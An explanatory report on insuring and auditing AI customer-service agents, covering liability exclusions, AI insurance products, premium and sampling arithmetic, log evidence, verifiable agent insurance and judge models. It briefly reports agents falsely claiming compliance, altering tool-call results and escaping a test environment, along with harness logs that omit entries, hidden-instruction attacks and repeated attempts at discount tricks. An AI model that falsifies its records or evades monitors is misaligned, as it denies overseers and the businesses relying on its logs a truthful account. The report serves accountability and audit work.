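Insurers have started to address AI explicitly in their policies, mostly by excluding it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers build their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, the American association of independent insurance agents, all three define generative AI as any system that has learned from data and can produce text, images, code or other content, a definition that includes any agent built on a language model.

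| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Injury and property damage |

Under CG 40 47, a shop's insurer could refuse to pay for the scald from the kettle. The form wouldn't affect losses from refunds and discounts, because general liability insurance never covered them. The form therefore removes most of the protection this insurance gave against an agent's mistakes.

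The words "arising out of" could exclude a wide range of claims. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally, but may still lose cover for a later claim. Jones Day's *A-Eye” on Coverage* argues that courts should read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. Jones Day advises policyholders, but this principle is well established in American insurance law. It is unclear how far it will help policyholders here because there is no leading case on the new exclusions yet, as a lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026).

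Insurers have prepared to use the forms. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. But an insurer that files one form in 40 states creates at least 40 records, so the number of insurers is much smaller. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the filings early in the year. It also warns that insurers often file a form to keep it in reserve and then apply it only to some customers.

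These counts can't show what share of policies contain an exclusion. Verisk's vice president for liability, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but his company sells replacement cover, so he had an interest in saying this.

The forms are American, and the retailer's English insurer has its own wording. But *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* notes that insurers worldwide draw on ISO's forms, so the retailer should check for similar wording when it renews its cover.

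Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability insurance applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". According to Jones Day, it defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would probably include a spam filter. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion also extends to a business's policies and procedures on AI. If investors sued the retailer's directors for relying on four sentences to control the agent, the insurer could use this exclusion to refuse the claim.

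Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover without adding a labelled exclusion, by changing a definition or the basic policy form, and that a business may notice only when it makes a claim.

### Insurance written for AI

A few companies sell affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses. Armilla, which sells insurance on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, launched its policy in April 2025. HSB, an American specialist insurer owned by Munich Re, announced one for small businesses in March 2026. AIUC and Testudo sell others. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 AI insurance products, ordinary types of cover and exclusions.

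| Seller | Who can buy | Limit | What it covers | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Developers and deployers, including retailers, through US and Canadian brokers | $25 million in total, $5 million per model | Legal costs and liabilities when AI fails to perform as intended | The failure must lead to damages |
| AIUC | Businesses with AI agents | $50 million | Agents' false statements, data leaks and intellectual property infringements | An audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 |
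| HSB | Small and mid-sized firms, through their existing insurer | Insurers can approve up to $100,000 themselves | Others' claims for injury, property damage and advertising injury | The firm's insurer must be an HSB partner |
| Testudo | US companies that use other firms' AI | $8.5 million | Others' financial loss, injury, property damage and some data disclosures | Not open to AI developers and vendors |

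HSB's insurance covers almost exactly what CG 40 47 excludes. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, partner insurers add it to their own policies, subject to regulators' approval. HSB's cover would help with the scald but not with a customer's purely financial loss. Testudo's cover is closer to what a shop with an AI customer-service agent needs, because it includes financial losses from errors and misstatements in AI outputs.

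None of these descriptions clearly includes the retailer's own £400,000 loss. Trout and colleagues say that businesses need cover for both their own losses and claims by others, but most of the cover these sellers advertise is for claims by others. A retailer that wants cover for bad discounts has to ask for it specifically.

The retailer would also need to check what "perform as intended" means in Armilla's policy, which Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* describes as a new and broad trigger. The retailer intended its agent to follow the four rules, but if the vendor's documentation says the agent may skip a rule, an insurer could argue that it performed as the vendor intended. The answer depends on the policy's exact wording, which Leung and colleagues did not examine. They recorded insurers' public statements about their products, and they warn that these statements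 don't predict whether an insurer would pay a particular claim.

A business with several policies can face a new argument about which one pays. Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer sell a package that settles this in advance, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. Chaucer's policy responds first to break-ins and system outages, and Armilla's responds to the AI's behaviour.

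An English shop has less choice, even though much of the money behind these products comes from London. Armilla and Testudo sell in North America, and the law firm Ropes & Gray says that specialist insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, often refuse risks from language models as too unpredictable to price. The shop's best chance may be an ordinary policy with wording added to cover AI. The London insurance firm CFC is among those adding such wording to professional and cyber policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

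### The price of an unknown violation rate

Suppose an insurer did agree to cover losses like the one from the 80% code. The retailer would pay the first £10,000 (the deductible), leaving the insurer to pay £390,000. If such a loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, it costs the insurer £3,900 a year on average. The insurer must also pay its staff and brokers and earn a return, so suppose that claims equal 60% of its premiums:

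> 1% × £390,000 ÷ 0.6 = £6,500 a year

If the insurer knows so little about the agent that it must assume a 5% chance of a claim, the premium is £32,500, which is more than the £24,000 the retailer pays for the agent itself. Of that premium, £26,000 is due to the insurer's lack of information and buys no extra cover. All of these figures are assumptions.

The violation rate could explain a difference of this size. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of conversations commits about 500 breaches a year. If one breach in 50,000 causes a £400,000 loss, the yearly chance of such a loss is about 1%. At a violation rate of 5%, there are 2,500 breaches a year and the chance is about 5%.

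An insurer that waits for claims will learn only slowly which rate is right. Suppose it thinks the two rates are equally likely and charges the average premium, £19,500. A year without a disaster is very likely at either rate, so it should reduce the premium by only about £270. After ten such years the premium would still be about £16,900, and the vendor would have changed the model many times.

An insurer could answer the question much faster by reading 300 randomly chosen conversations. An agent with a 1% rate would break a rule in about three of them, and one with a 5% rate in about 15. If the insurer took seven or fewer breaches to indicate the lower rate and more than seven the higher, it would classify either agent correctly about 98% of the time. Assuming five minutes per conversation, the reading would take 25 hours.

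The calculation unrealistically assumes that the same share of breaches is serious for every agent. An agent with no discount tool can't create an 80% discount code, however often it pays refunds a day late. So an insurer should ask about the agent's tools and limits as well as its violation rate. Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on test results, safeguards and the amount of use. Usage matters because an agent that handles twice as many conversations has about twice as many chances to go wrong, even if its violation rate stays the same.

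Some insurers ask for much less. A founder of Testudo told S&P Global that it could produce a quote within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business, its use of AI and its model provider. This is convenient for a small shop, but an insurer that sets prices using only those facts can't charge the shop less for limiting its discount codes. If every shop pays £19,500, the careful ones, whose claims average £3,900, have good reason to leave. If they do, the insurer is left with the risky shops and has to charge £32,500, a problem economists call adverse selection.

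The retailer might not buy the cover even at the lower price. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurers' research body, found that over 90% of businesses were interested in cover for generative AI, and that two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. If the retailer now spends £5,000 a year on insurance (an assumed figure), 10% more is £500.

### When one fault reaches many customers

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops like the retailer, each with a 1% yearly chance of a £390,000 claim, and collects £6.5 million a year in premiums. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing £3.9 million. Its premiums would exceed its claims in about 97 years out of 100.

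Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and that there is a 1% yearly chance of a faulty update that makes them all give away stock. The average cost is still £3.9 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and £390 million in the bad one, which is 60 times its premiums. To be sure of paying, it would need about £380 million of extra capital. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting that at risk, they would add about £30,000 to each shop's premium. (These figures are also assumptions.)

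The real risk falls between these extremes. Shops use different platforms and give their agents different tools, so a single fault is unlikely to cost them all the same amount. But they can't spread themselves across many models, because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only genuinely new problem for insurers among those they studied. Insurers already handle hurricanes, which also produce thousands of claims at once, by passing part of the risk to other insurers and investors. Everyone can check a hurricane's name, date and wind speed, but there are no equivalent facts to check when a model becomes slightly worse at following refund rules, so it is hard to write a contract that pays out when this happens. None of the products in their study covers the combined losses of many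 customers.

Insurers can exclude such events from coverage. Trout and colleagues recommend that they exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the companies that provide the models. Under such a clause, the retailer would have to argue with its insurer, as it already had with its vendor, about whether the model, the harness or the wording of the rules caused the 80% code. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing records could help the retailer. Trout and colleagues themselves say that such exclusions are unenforceable without good logs.

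### Answers on the application form

Suppose the insurer asks on its application form, "Does your system enforce limits on what the agent can give away?" The owner remembers writing the four rules and ticks "yes", but knows only that the limits are written down.

Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk. Its statements of fact must be substantially correct, and it must disclose the important things it knows or would have found through a reasonable search. A reasonable search probably includes reading the vendor's help pages and emailing to ask whether anything enforces the limits. If the answer on the form was wrong, the consequences depend on the retailer's state of mind and on what the insurer would have done if given the right answer.

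| What went wrong | What the insurer may do about the £390,000 claim |
|---|---|
| The retailer knew the answer was wrong, or didn't care | Pay nothing and keep the premium |
| An honest or careless mistake, and the insurer would have refused cover | Pay nothing and return the premium |
| An honest or careless mistake, and the insurer would have charged £32,500 instead of £6,500 | Pay a fifth, £78,000 |
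| The insurer would have offered the same terms anyway | Pay in full |

In the third case, the retailer would bear £322,000 of its £400,000 loss. The mistake would be hard to call honest if someone at the retailer had read a warning on the vendor's help page that the agent could skip a live rule.

The closest precedent is a cyber insurance case from 2022, when the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, to cancel its policy after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check when people log in. Travelers said this protected only the firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation within weeks, so it lost its cover and no court ruled on the argument. A retailer whose AI agent has a real limit on refunds but none on discount codes is in much the same position.

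The retailer could answer the question more safely like this:

> We have told the agent not to offer unauthorised discounts, but we don't know of any software that enforces this. Our payment system blocks refunds above £200 from the agent's login. We last tested that limit on 3 November.

An insurer might charge more or refuse cover after reading that. But the retailer would learn the insurer's decision before a loss, while it could still disconnect the discount tool.

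The insurer may also make a control a condition of cover, for example by requiring the £200 refund ceiling to stay switched on. If an update switched the ceiling off and the agent then created the 80% code, the retailer could rely on another part of the Act. Unless the policy validly says otherwise, an insurer can't refuse a claim because a safety condition was broken if the breach could not have increased the risk of that loss in those circumstances. The retailer could argue that the missing refund ceiling did not affect the risk of a loss from discount codes. It could not argue this if the loss came from refunds.

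### Insurers as private regulators

Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will help prevent accidents as well as pay claims. Insurers lose money when customers have accidents, so they have a reason to find out which precautions work and to charge less to firms that take them. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists set up a project to pool data on claims, and doctors used the findings to develop safety practices that earned discounts of 15% to 25%. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other advances in medicine probably contributed.

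Such a regulator could suit the retailer well, because a government agency may never examine a shop with 40 staff, while an insurer renews the shop's policy every year. One start-up, Harbor, plans to go further by monitoring its customers' agents, blocking bad tool calls and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer like this would build the checks for a firm without engineers and would lose money if they failed.

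One objection is that insurers don't yet know which precautions work. The anaesthesia programme learned from claims, but Leung and colleagues found no published record of losses for any of the AI insurance products they studied. Armilla and AIUC had each been selling cover for less than two years. Leung and colleagues also mention a companion study that compared AI cover with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's performance, which appeared in none of the incidents. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Drift rarely makes the news, so it may cause harm that public records miss, but the comparison suggests that sellers aren't basing their cover on recorded harm.

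Trout and colleagues accept that past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months, and propose testing agents directly instead. This works well for common breaches, as the 300 conversations show, but less well for the rare ones that cost £400,000. If one breach in 50,000 is that serious, no affordable test will measure how often such breaches happen, so the insurer has to judge the risk from the agent's tools and limits.

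Money is a bigger obstacle for small customers. A £6,500 premium leaves an insurer £2,600 after average claims to cover all its costs and profit, which isn't enough to pay an engineer to examine the agent. An insurer that insists on an audit can also lose the customer to one that doesn't. Big “I” reports that Testudo's cover comes without "invasive, time-consuming audits", which will appeal to busy shopkeepers. An insurer could spread the cost by examining a vendor's platform once for all the shops that use it, but it would still need to ask each shop how it had set up its agent.

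An insurer also has little reason to prevent harm that it doesn't pay for. If the agent wrongly refuses a £30 refund, the customer usually gives up and the insurer pays nothing. An insurer that covers excessive refunds would even prefer an agent that refuses doubtful requests, while the UK's consumer regulator would want the agent to grant the valid ones. So insurers may get quite good at preventing agents from issuing 80% discount codes but do little for customers who are wrongly refused refunds.

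Insurers could start by asking, "What is the largest refund your payment system will accept from the agent's login, and when did you last test it?" A shop without engineers can get the answer from its integrator, and an insurer can check it after a loss. This is a better question than "Do you have a policy on refunds?", because any shop can easily say yes to that.

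## What an agent's records can prove

An insurer that asks about a refund ceiling learns what the payment system allows. But to decide who pays after a loss, the retailer, its vendor and its insurer have to agree on what happened in a particular conversation that probably nobody was watching. Their main evidence is the execution trace, which records the agent's tool calls, their contents and results, and any approvals.

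A retailer's claim that "our agent follows our refund rules" is too vague for any record to prove. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check the claim, who writes those records, and how to decide from them whether the claim is true. The retailer could instead claim that every refund above £200 in November had a manager's approval for that order and amount, as shown by the payment company's statement and the approval tool's log.

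### What the record of one refund must hold

Suppose the agent refunds £260 and the retailer says that no manager approved it. The parties would need these records:

| Record | What it helps to settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The four rules as they stood that day | Whether the £200 limit was in force | The vendor, and the retailer if the platform keeps old versions |
| The exact text the model received | Whether the harness left the rule out | The vendor |
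| The versions of the model and harness | Whether an update came just before the breach | The vendor |
| What the tools returned, such as earlier refunds | Whether the agent had the facts it needed | The vendor; the order system has the originals |
| The refund request, with order number and amount | What the agent tried to do | The vendor |
| The payment | Whether the money moved | The payment company |
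| The approval, with name, time, order and amount | Whether anyone authorised this refund | Whoever runs the approval tool |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied. Even a log of 50,000 conversations is useless for checking the £200 rule if it records "refund issued" without the amount. The paper also describes a system that checks each tool call and signs a full record of it, typically adding 8.3 milliseconds, so vendors can't easily blame delays for incomplete records.

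A missing record doesn't prove a breach either. If the approval tool's log for that afternoon was lost, the manager may still have approved the refund. Zhao and colleagues would call the question undecidable and have the auditor name the record that would have settled it.

Records of approval need particular care. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window before one email went out, but the separate system that issues approvals has no approval for it. If that system's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. A line in the agent's log that reads "manager approved" is weak evidence that a manager approved £260 on an order, while an entry for that amount and order in the approval tool is strong evidence. Even that entry can't show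 that the manager read the request before approving it.

### Who writes the record

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives agent developers the job of building the logs and deployers the job of configuring and protecting them. A retailer that rents its agent can configure and protect the logs only if the vendor's settings allow it. Regulation and the contract may entitle the retailer to a copy of the logs, but the copy could still be wrong.

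The agent's own account is the least reliable evidence. Agents often falsely report that they complied, and some have tampered with evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* cites an investigation into OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A refund agent is much less likely to do this, but it still shouldn't be able to edit the records used to judge it.

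The harness's log is better, though it also has only one writer. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, lost information without anyone interfering. If the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. Records from 19 out of 28 runs were missing refusals of this or a similar kind, and nothing in those records suggested a gap.

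Vendors may offer a "tamper-proof" log, which usually relies on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so later edits break the chain. But a hash can't show that an entry was true or complete when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out or invent entries while writing the log, and the chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

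Careful reading misses many altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Comparing the records with a second log kept outside the harness worked far better. On a new set of runs, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

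The payment company already keeps a second log of the retailer's refunds. Once a month, someone could compare it with the agent's log in a spreadsheet. A refund that appears only in the payment company's log means that the agent's log has a gap or that someone else used the agent's login. A refund that appears only in the agent's log may mean that a customer is still waiting for money. This comparison takes no engineering, provided the vendor lets the retailer download the agent's tool calls.

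The comparison doesn't cover refusals and promises. If the vendor's log is missing the message in which the agent refused a valid refund, the customer's screenshot may be the only record of the refusal.

### A deposit that pays out when records show a breach

The deposit scheme in *Holding Agents Accountable*, which four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed, would settle some disputes from records alone. They call it verifiable agent insurance. With the vendor as provider and the retailer as the party entitled to claim, it would work like this:

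1. The vendor turns a promise into a program, for example one that looks for refunds above £200 without a matching approval. It puts a hash of the program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite, so it can't quietly change the promise later.
2. It deposits money with a program on the blockchain and sets the payment for each proven breach.
3. While the agent works, software in the harness records its tool calls, their results and any approvals. The vendor keeps this trace but regularly puts hashes of it on the blockchain. The retailer gets a signed receipt after every record.
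4. If the retailer finds a breach, it files a claim and puts down a bond, which it loses if the claim fails.
5. The vendor has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and runs the program.
6. If the program finds a breach, or the trace is missing or altered, the retailer gets the payment and its bond back.

Nobody has to establish why the agent broke the rule. The overhead is also low, at under a tenth of a second per tool call and less than one US cent per session in the researchers' tests.

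The receipts are essential. In one trial, the researchers deleted a forbidden action from the trace before its hash reached the blockchain. A claim without a receipt failed because the remaining trace looked clean, but the same claim succeeded with a receipt.

The scheme assumes that the vendor has connected the recording software correctly to every relevant tool and that nobody has modified the software. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that this is a strong assumption. If the vendor connected the refund tool but forgot the one that creates discount codes, the retailer would have records of its refunds but no record of the 80% discount code.

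The scheme also covers only objective rules. To see how many breaches it could detect, the researchers wrote promises for three existing tests and ran them on recorded agent runs. They then changed the harness in two of the tests to record more information as structured data (labelled fields that a program can read). The percentages show the share of runs with a breach that the programs flagged.

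| Test | Runs with a breach | Flagged with original records | Flagged with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads | 427 | 93.4% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench: airline and shop customer service | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| ClawsBench: office tasks | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All three | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8%, using the original AgentDojo result |

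The overall figures mostly reflect hidden attacks, which are much easier to catch this way than ordinary customer-service mistakes. In the customer-service test, checks of the original records missed more than four fifths of the runs with a breach. One reason is that a customer's agreement to a change appeared only as a sentence in the chat, which the program couldn't interpret. The researchers added a tool that asks for approval of an exact action and stores the answer as data. This and similar changes more than tripled the detection rate.

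Of the 110 customer-service runs that the programs still missed, 81 involved whether something the agent told the customer had any basis in the conversation or the tools' results. The retailer's rule against unauthorised promises raises the same problem. Better records of tool calls wouldn't help much, because somebody or something still has to interpret what the agent said.

The results also depend on the labels used to score them. Three language models voted on whether each customer-service and office run contained a breach, and two people checked a sample of 30 runs from each test. In the office sample, the people found five breaches and the models had flagged only one of them, so the figures for that test, ClawsBench, are close to meaningless. In the customer-service sample, the models and people agreed on 27 of the 30 runs.

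### Why most flags can be false

The programs also flagged 6.7% of the runs without a breach, or 7.4% with structured records. That may sound tolerable, but breaches are rare. Suppose the retailer checks 1,000 conversations and its agent breaks a rule in 1% of them (an assumed rate). Ten conversations contain a breach and 990 don't:

> True flags: 10 × 63.6% = about 6
>
> False flags: 990 × 6.7% = about 66
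>
> Share of flags that are real: about 9%

With structured records, about 8 flags would be true and 73 false, so the share of true flags would rise only to about 10%. For half the flags to be true at the original detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6%.

Such flags are still useful for deciding what to read. Over the retailer's 50,000 conversations a year, the check would produce about 3,600 flags. Reading the flagged conversations would take roughly 300 hours at the assumed five minutes each, and would uncover about 318 of the year's 500 breaches. Finding as many by reading conversations at random would take about 2,650 hours. But the flags are a poor basis for automatic action. If the retailer reversed every flagged refund without review, it would wrong about ten customers for each breach it corrected. It would also miss the other 182 breaches, which the check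 would not flag.

These rates may not carry over to the retailer. The customer-service test used small models and had only one false alarm in 53 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. The rate also depends on the type of rule. With complete records, a check of the £200 limit should almost never be wrong. But of the 22 false alarms with structured records, 15 occurred because a user had given permission only in the chat. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and supplied her address, but the program flagged the email because the address wasn't on its list. The other seven came from disagreements about what a rule meant. The retailer would need to measure the false alarm rate for each of its own rules.

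### How well judge models find breaches

A business can use a judge model, a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the agent broke a written rule about what it says.

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 318 simulated conversations in airlines, healthcare and insurance. They started with real companies' guidelines and generated many more from them. They then gave the simulated agent incompatible versions of some rules, so they knew which replies broke the originals. To make the test hard, they looked for replacements whose effects another judge model had missed. The conversations averaged 3.7 breaches each. The ranges below cover the three industries.

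| Judge model | Replies with a breach that it flagged | Conversations it judged correctly throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15–27% | 0–3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar conversations | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column is a demanding measure because the judge had to identify the relevant rule for every reply as well as decide whether the agent had broken it. GPT-5's most common mistake was confusing similar rules. It also marked some compliant replies as violations, based on requirements that weren't in the rules, and marked others as compliant when they only resembled what a rule required. For example, one airline rule required the agent to transfer a customer whose wheelchair had been damaged. The agent handled the claim itself,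 and GPT-5 marked this as compliant.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer judges may do better. But the test is easier than the retailer's problem in one way, because every planted breach, such as a missing question or a wrong step, had to be visible in the text. The guidelines included rules such as "always show empathy", but Yang and colleagues didn't plant breaches of those. A high score therefore doesn't show that a judge can recognise a reasonable complaint.

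Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, built a small judge fast enough to use while an agent is working. It reads the conversation once and answers a list of questions about it with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It can answer 1,000 questions in under two seconds on one powerful processor.

Pitis and colleagues tested several trained versions of their judge on 417 questions about 50 real phone calls concerning insurance benefits. The best answered 87% correctly, but the larger versions wrongly passed 19% to 26% of the violations, usually with high confidence. Having a person review only the doubtful cases therefore adds little protection. The main version flagged something in 84.7% of the calls that contained a violation, and adding a review of the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts raised this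 only to 87.4%. Pitis and colleagues conclude that their judge isn't yet reliable enough for governance on its own, and recommend it for monitoring and for passing cases to a stronger judge or a person.

Their judge also needs questions that a person could answer from the transcript alone. "Did the agent offer credit for a parcel more than three days late?" would qualify if the conversation gave the dates. A vague policy must first be broken into questions like this, and some of its meaning can be lost in the process. In another of their tests, a larger judge model scored 0.92 out of 1 with the original rules and 0.81 with questions derived from them.

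### One model certifying another

Suppose a retailer gives its agent the rule "Offer goodwill credit when a complaint is reasonable." A customer complains that a parcel arrived two days late and missed a birthday. The agent offers nothing, because the retailer's terms don't promise a delivery date. A judge model checks the conversation against the rule and records that the agent complied because, like the agent, it takes "reasonable" to mean "justified under the terms". The owner, who wrote the rule, would have given the customer £10.

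The judge's verdict shows only that two models interpret the sentence in the same way. Suppose the owner considers 100 complaints reasonable, but both models classify only the same 70 as reasonable. The judge will report no breaches, though the owner would find 30. A shared misinterpretation is more likely when the same model serves as agent and judge, but it can also happen with different models.

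Disagreement among several judges can at least reveal that a rule is ambiguous. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open models acted as judges, applying 56 rules to real chatbot conversations. The rules were adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. For 20 of them, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, telling the judges how to interpret the text, for example narrowly or broadly, usually reduced the disagreement. But the judges could all agree on a narrow reading that the owner never intended.

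*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) traces this problem to the assumption that a contested word has one correct meaning for a model to find. It gives the example of an American judge who asked a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", although the word has several meanings. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) instead measures a rule's ambiguity by how much people would disagree when applying it to concrete cases.

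The retailer could do something similar by having two managers independently mark 50 past complaints as reasonable or not. If they disagree about ten, a report that the agent followed the goodwill rule 98% of the time is far more precise than the rule. They could settle those ten, give some of the 50 decisions to the judge as examples and test the judge on the rest. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that nobody use "verified" without naming who did the checking, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the agent. For the goodwill rule, the retailer should also state whose idea of "reasonable" the judge applied.

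## Whether a claim of compliance can be audited

When a business says its agent complies with its policy, it could mean that it has a policy, that it gave the agent the policy, that the agent follows the policy at some stated rate, or that the agent cannot break the policy. An auditor would need different evidence for each claim, and the retailer can't supply all of it.

| Claim | Evidence | Who can supply it |
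|---|---|---|
| We have a policy | The dated text of the rules | The retailer |
| We gave it to the agent | The exact text the model received in each conversation | The vendor |
| The agent follows it in at least 99% of conversations | A random sample of real conversations, and somebody to check them | The retailer, if it can download every transcript and tool call |
| The agent can't break it | Proof that software blocks the forbidden action on every route open to the agent | The integrator, the vendor or the payment company |

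Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. A £200 ceiling in the payment system limits refunds even if nobody wrote a rule about them. An agent can also break a rule it has received, as Lee and colleagues' agents did just after writing the rule down.

The easiest claim for a business to prove is that it has a policy, but the rules in the company handbook and the rules in the agent's settings can come to differ. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes keeping an agent's rules in a structured file with an owner, dates and a version number. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or refers it to a person, and lists the evidence the business must keep. Software can check that the file is complete and show what changed between versions, but this doesn't establish whether the agent obeyed the rules. The file also describes the live agent only if the platform uses it.

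The retailer can get some of the same benefit by adding a line such as "Version 7, 2 November 2026" to each of its rules. A screenshot of the settings would then show which version the retailer gave to the platform, but only the vendor's records could show that the model received the rule.

Testing can't prove that an agent is unable to break a rule, since the next attempt might succeed, so the evidence has to be about the software that blocks the action. For the £200 limit, the integrator could show that a £201 refund fails and list every other login, key and tool through which the agent could move money. The retailer should also word the claim narrowly. "The agent's login can't send a single refund above £200" may be true even though "the agent can't break our refund policy" is false, because two refunds of £150 would still go through.

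### The sample behind a stated rate

Suppose the retailer wants to claim that its agent breaks a rule in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. It picks *n* conversations at random, checks them all and finds no breach. If the true violation rate is *r*, each conversation has a probability of 1 − *r* of being clean, so the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The retailer can reject a rate of *r* or more at 95% confidence when that probability is no higher than 5%:

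> (1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05
>
> n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r)
>
> For r = 0.001: n ≥ 2.9957 ÷ 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so n = 2,995

"95% confidence" means that an agent with a violation rate of one in 1,000 or worse would produce a sample this clean at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean the retailer's claim has a 95% chance of being true. Dividing three by the violation rate gives the approximate sample size needed for this level of confidence, provided the sample contains no violations.

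| Claim | Clean conversations needed | Reading time at an assumed five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

To pass reliably, an agent must break rules much less often than the claim allows. Even if it broke a rule in only one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 2,995 would contain at least one breach about 26% of the time. The retailer could decide in advance to tolerate one breach, but it would then need to read about 4,740 conversations. If it finds a breach, it can't draw a new sample and publish only the clean one.

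The retailer's own agent has no realistic chance of passing. At its assumed violation rate of 1%, a sample of 2,995 of its conversations would contain about 30 breaches.

### What can undermine the result

Most of the retailer's customers ask about deliveries, so a breach rate across all conversations understates the rate in conversations where a rule applies. If one conversation in ten involves a rule (an assumed share), a sample of 2,995 with no breaches contains only about 300 in which the agent had a realistic opportunity to break one. For those conversations, the sample supports a claim of fewer than one breach in 100, which is the figure that matters to a customer asking for a refund.

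The sample also has to come from the period and customers that the claim covers. A sample from November won't include customers returning Christmas presents in January. Test conversations typed by staff are even less representative, because staff know the rules and tend to ask clear questions.

Random sampling measures how the agent treated the customers it had, so it can miss weaknesses that a hostile customer would look for. Suppose a certain trick gets a forbidden discount once in 200 attempts, no ordinary customer would think of it, and a hostile customer's own AI agent tries it 500 times. That agent has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone could then post the method on a forum. To make any claim about how its agent handles hostile customers, the retailer would need separate tests by people trying to break it, and their success rate would depend on how hard they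 tried.

A person or judge model reading the sample will miss some breaches. If the reader notices only half of them, finding none in a sample of 2,995 supports a claim that the breach rate is below one in 500. Some breaches, such as a refund based on a wrong delivery date, show up only in the order system.

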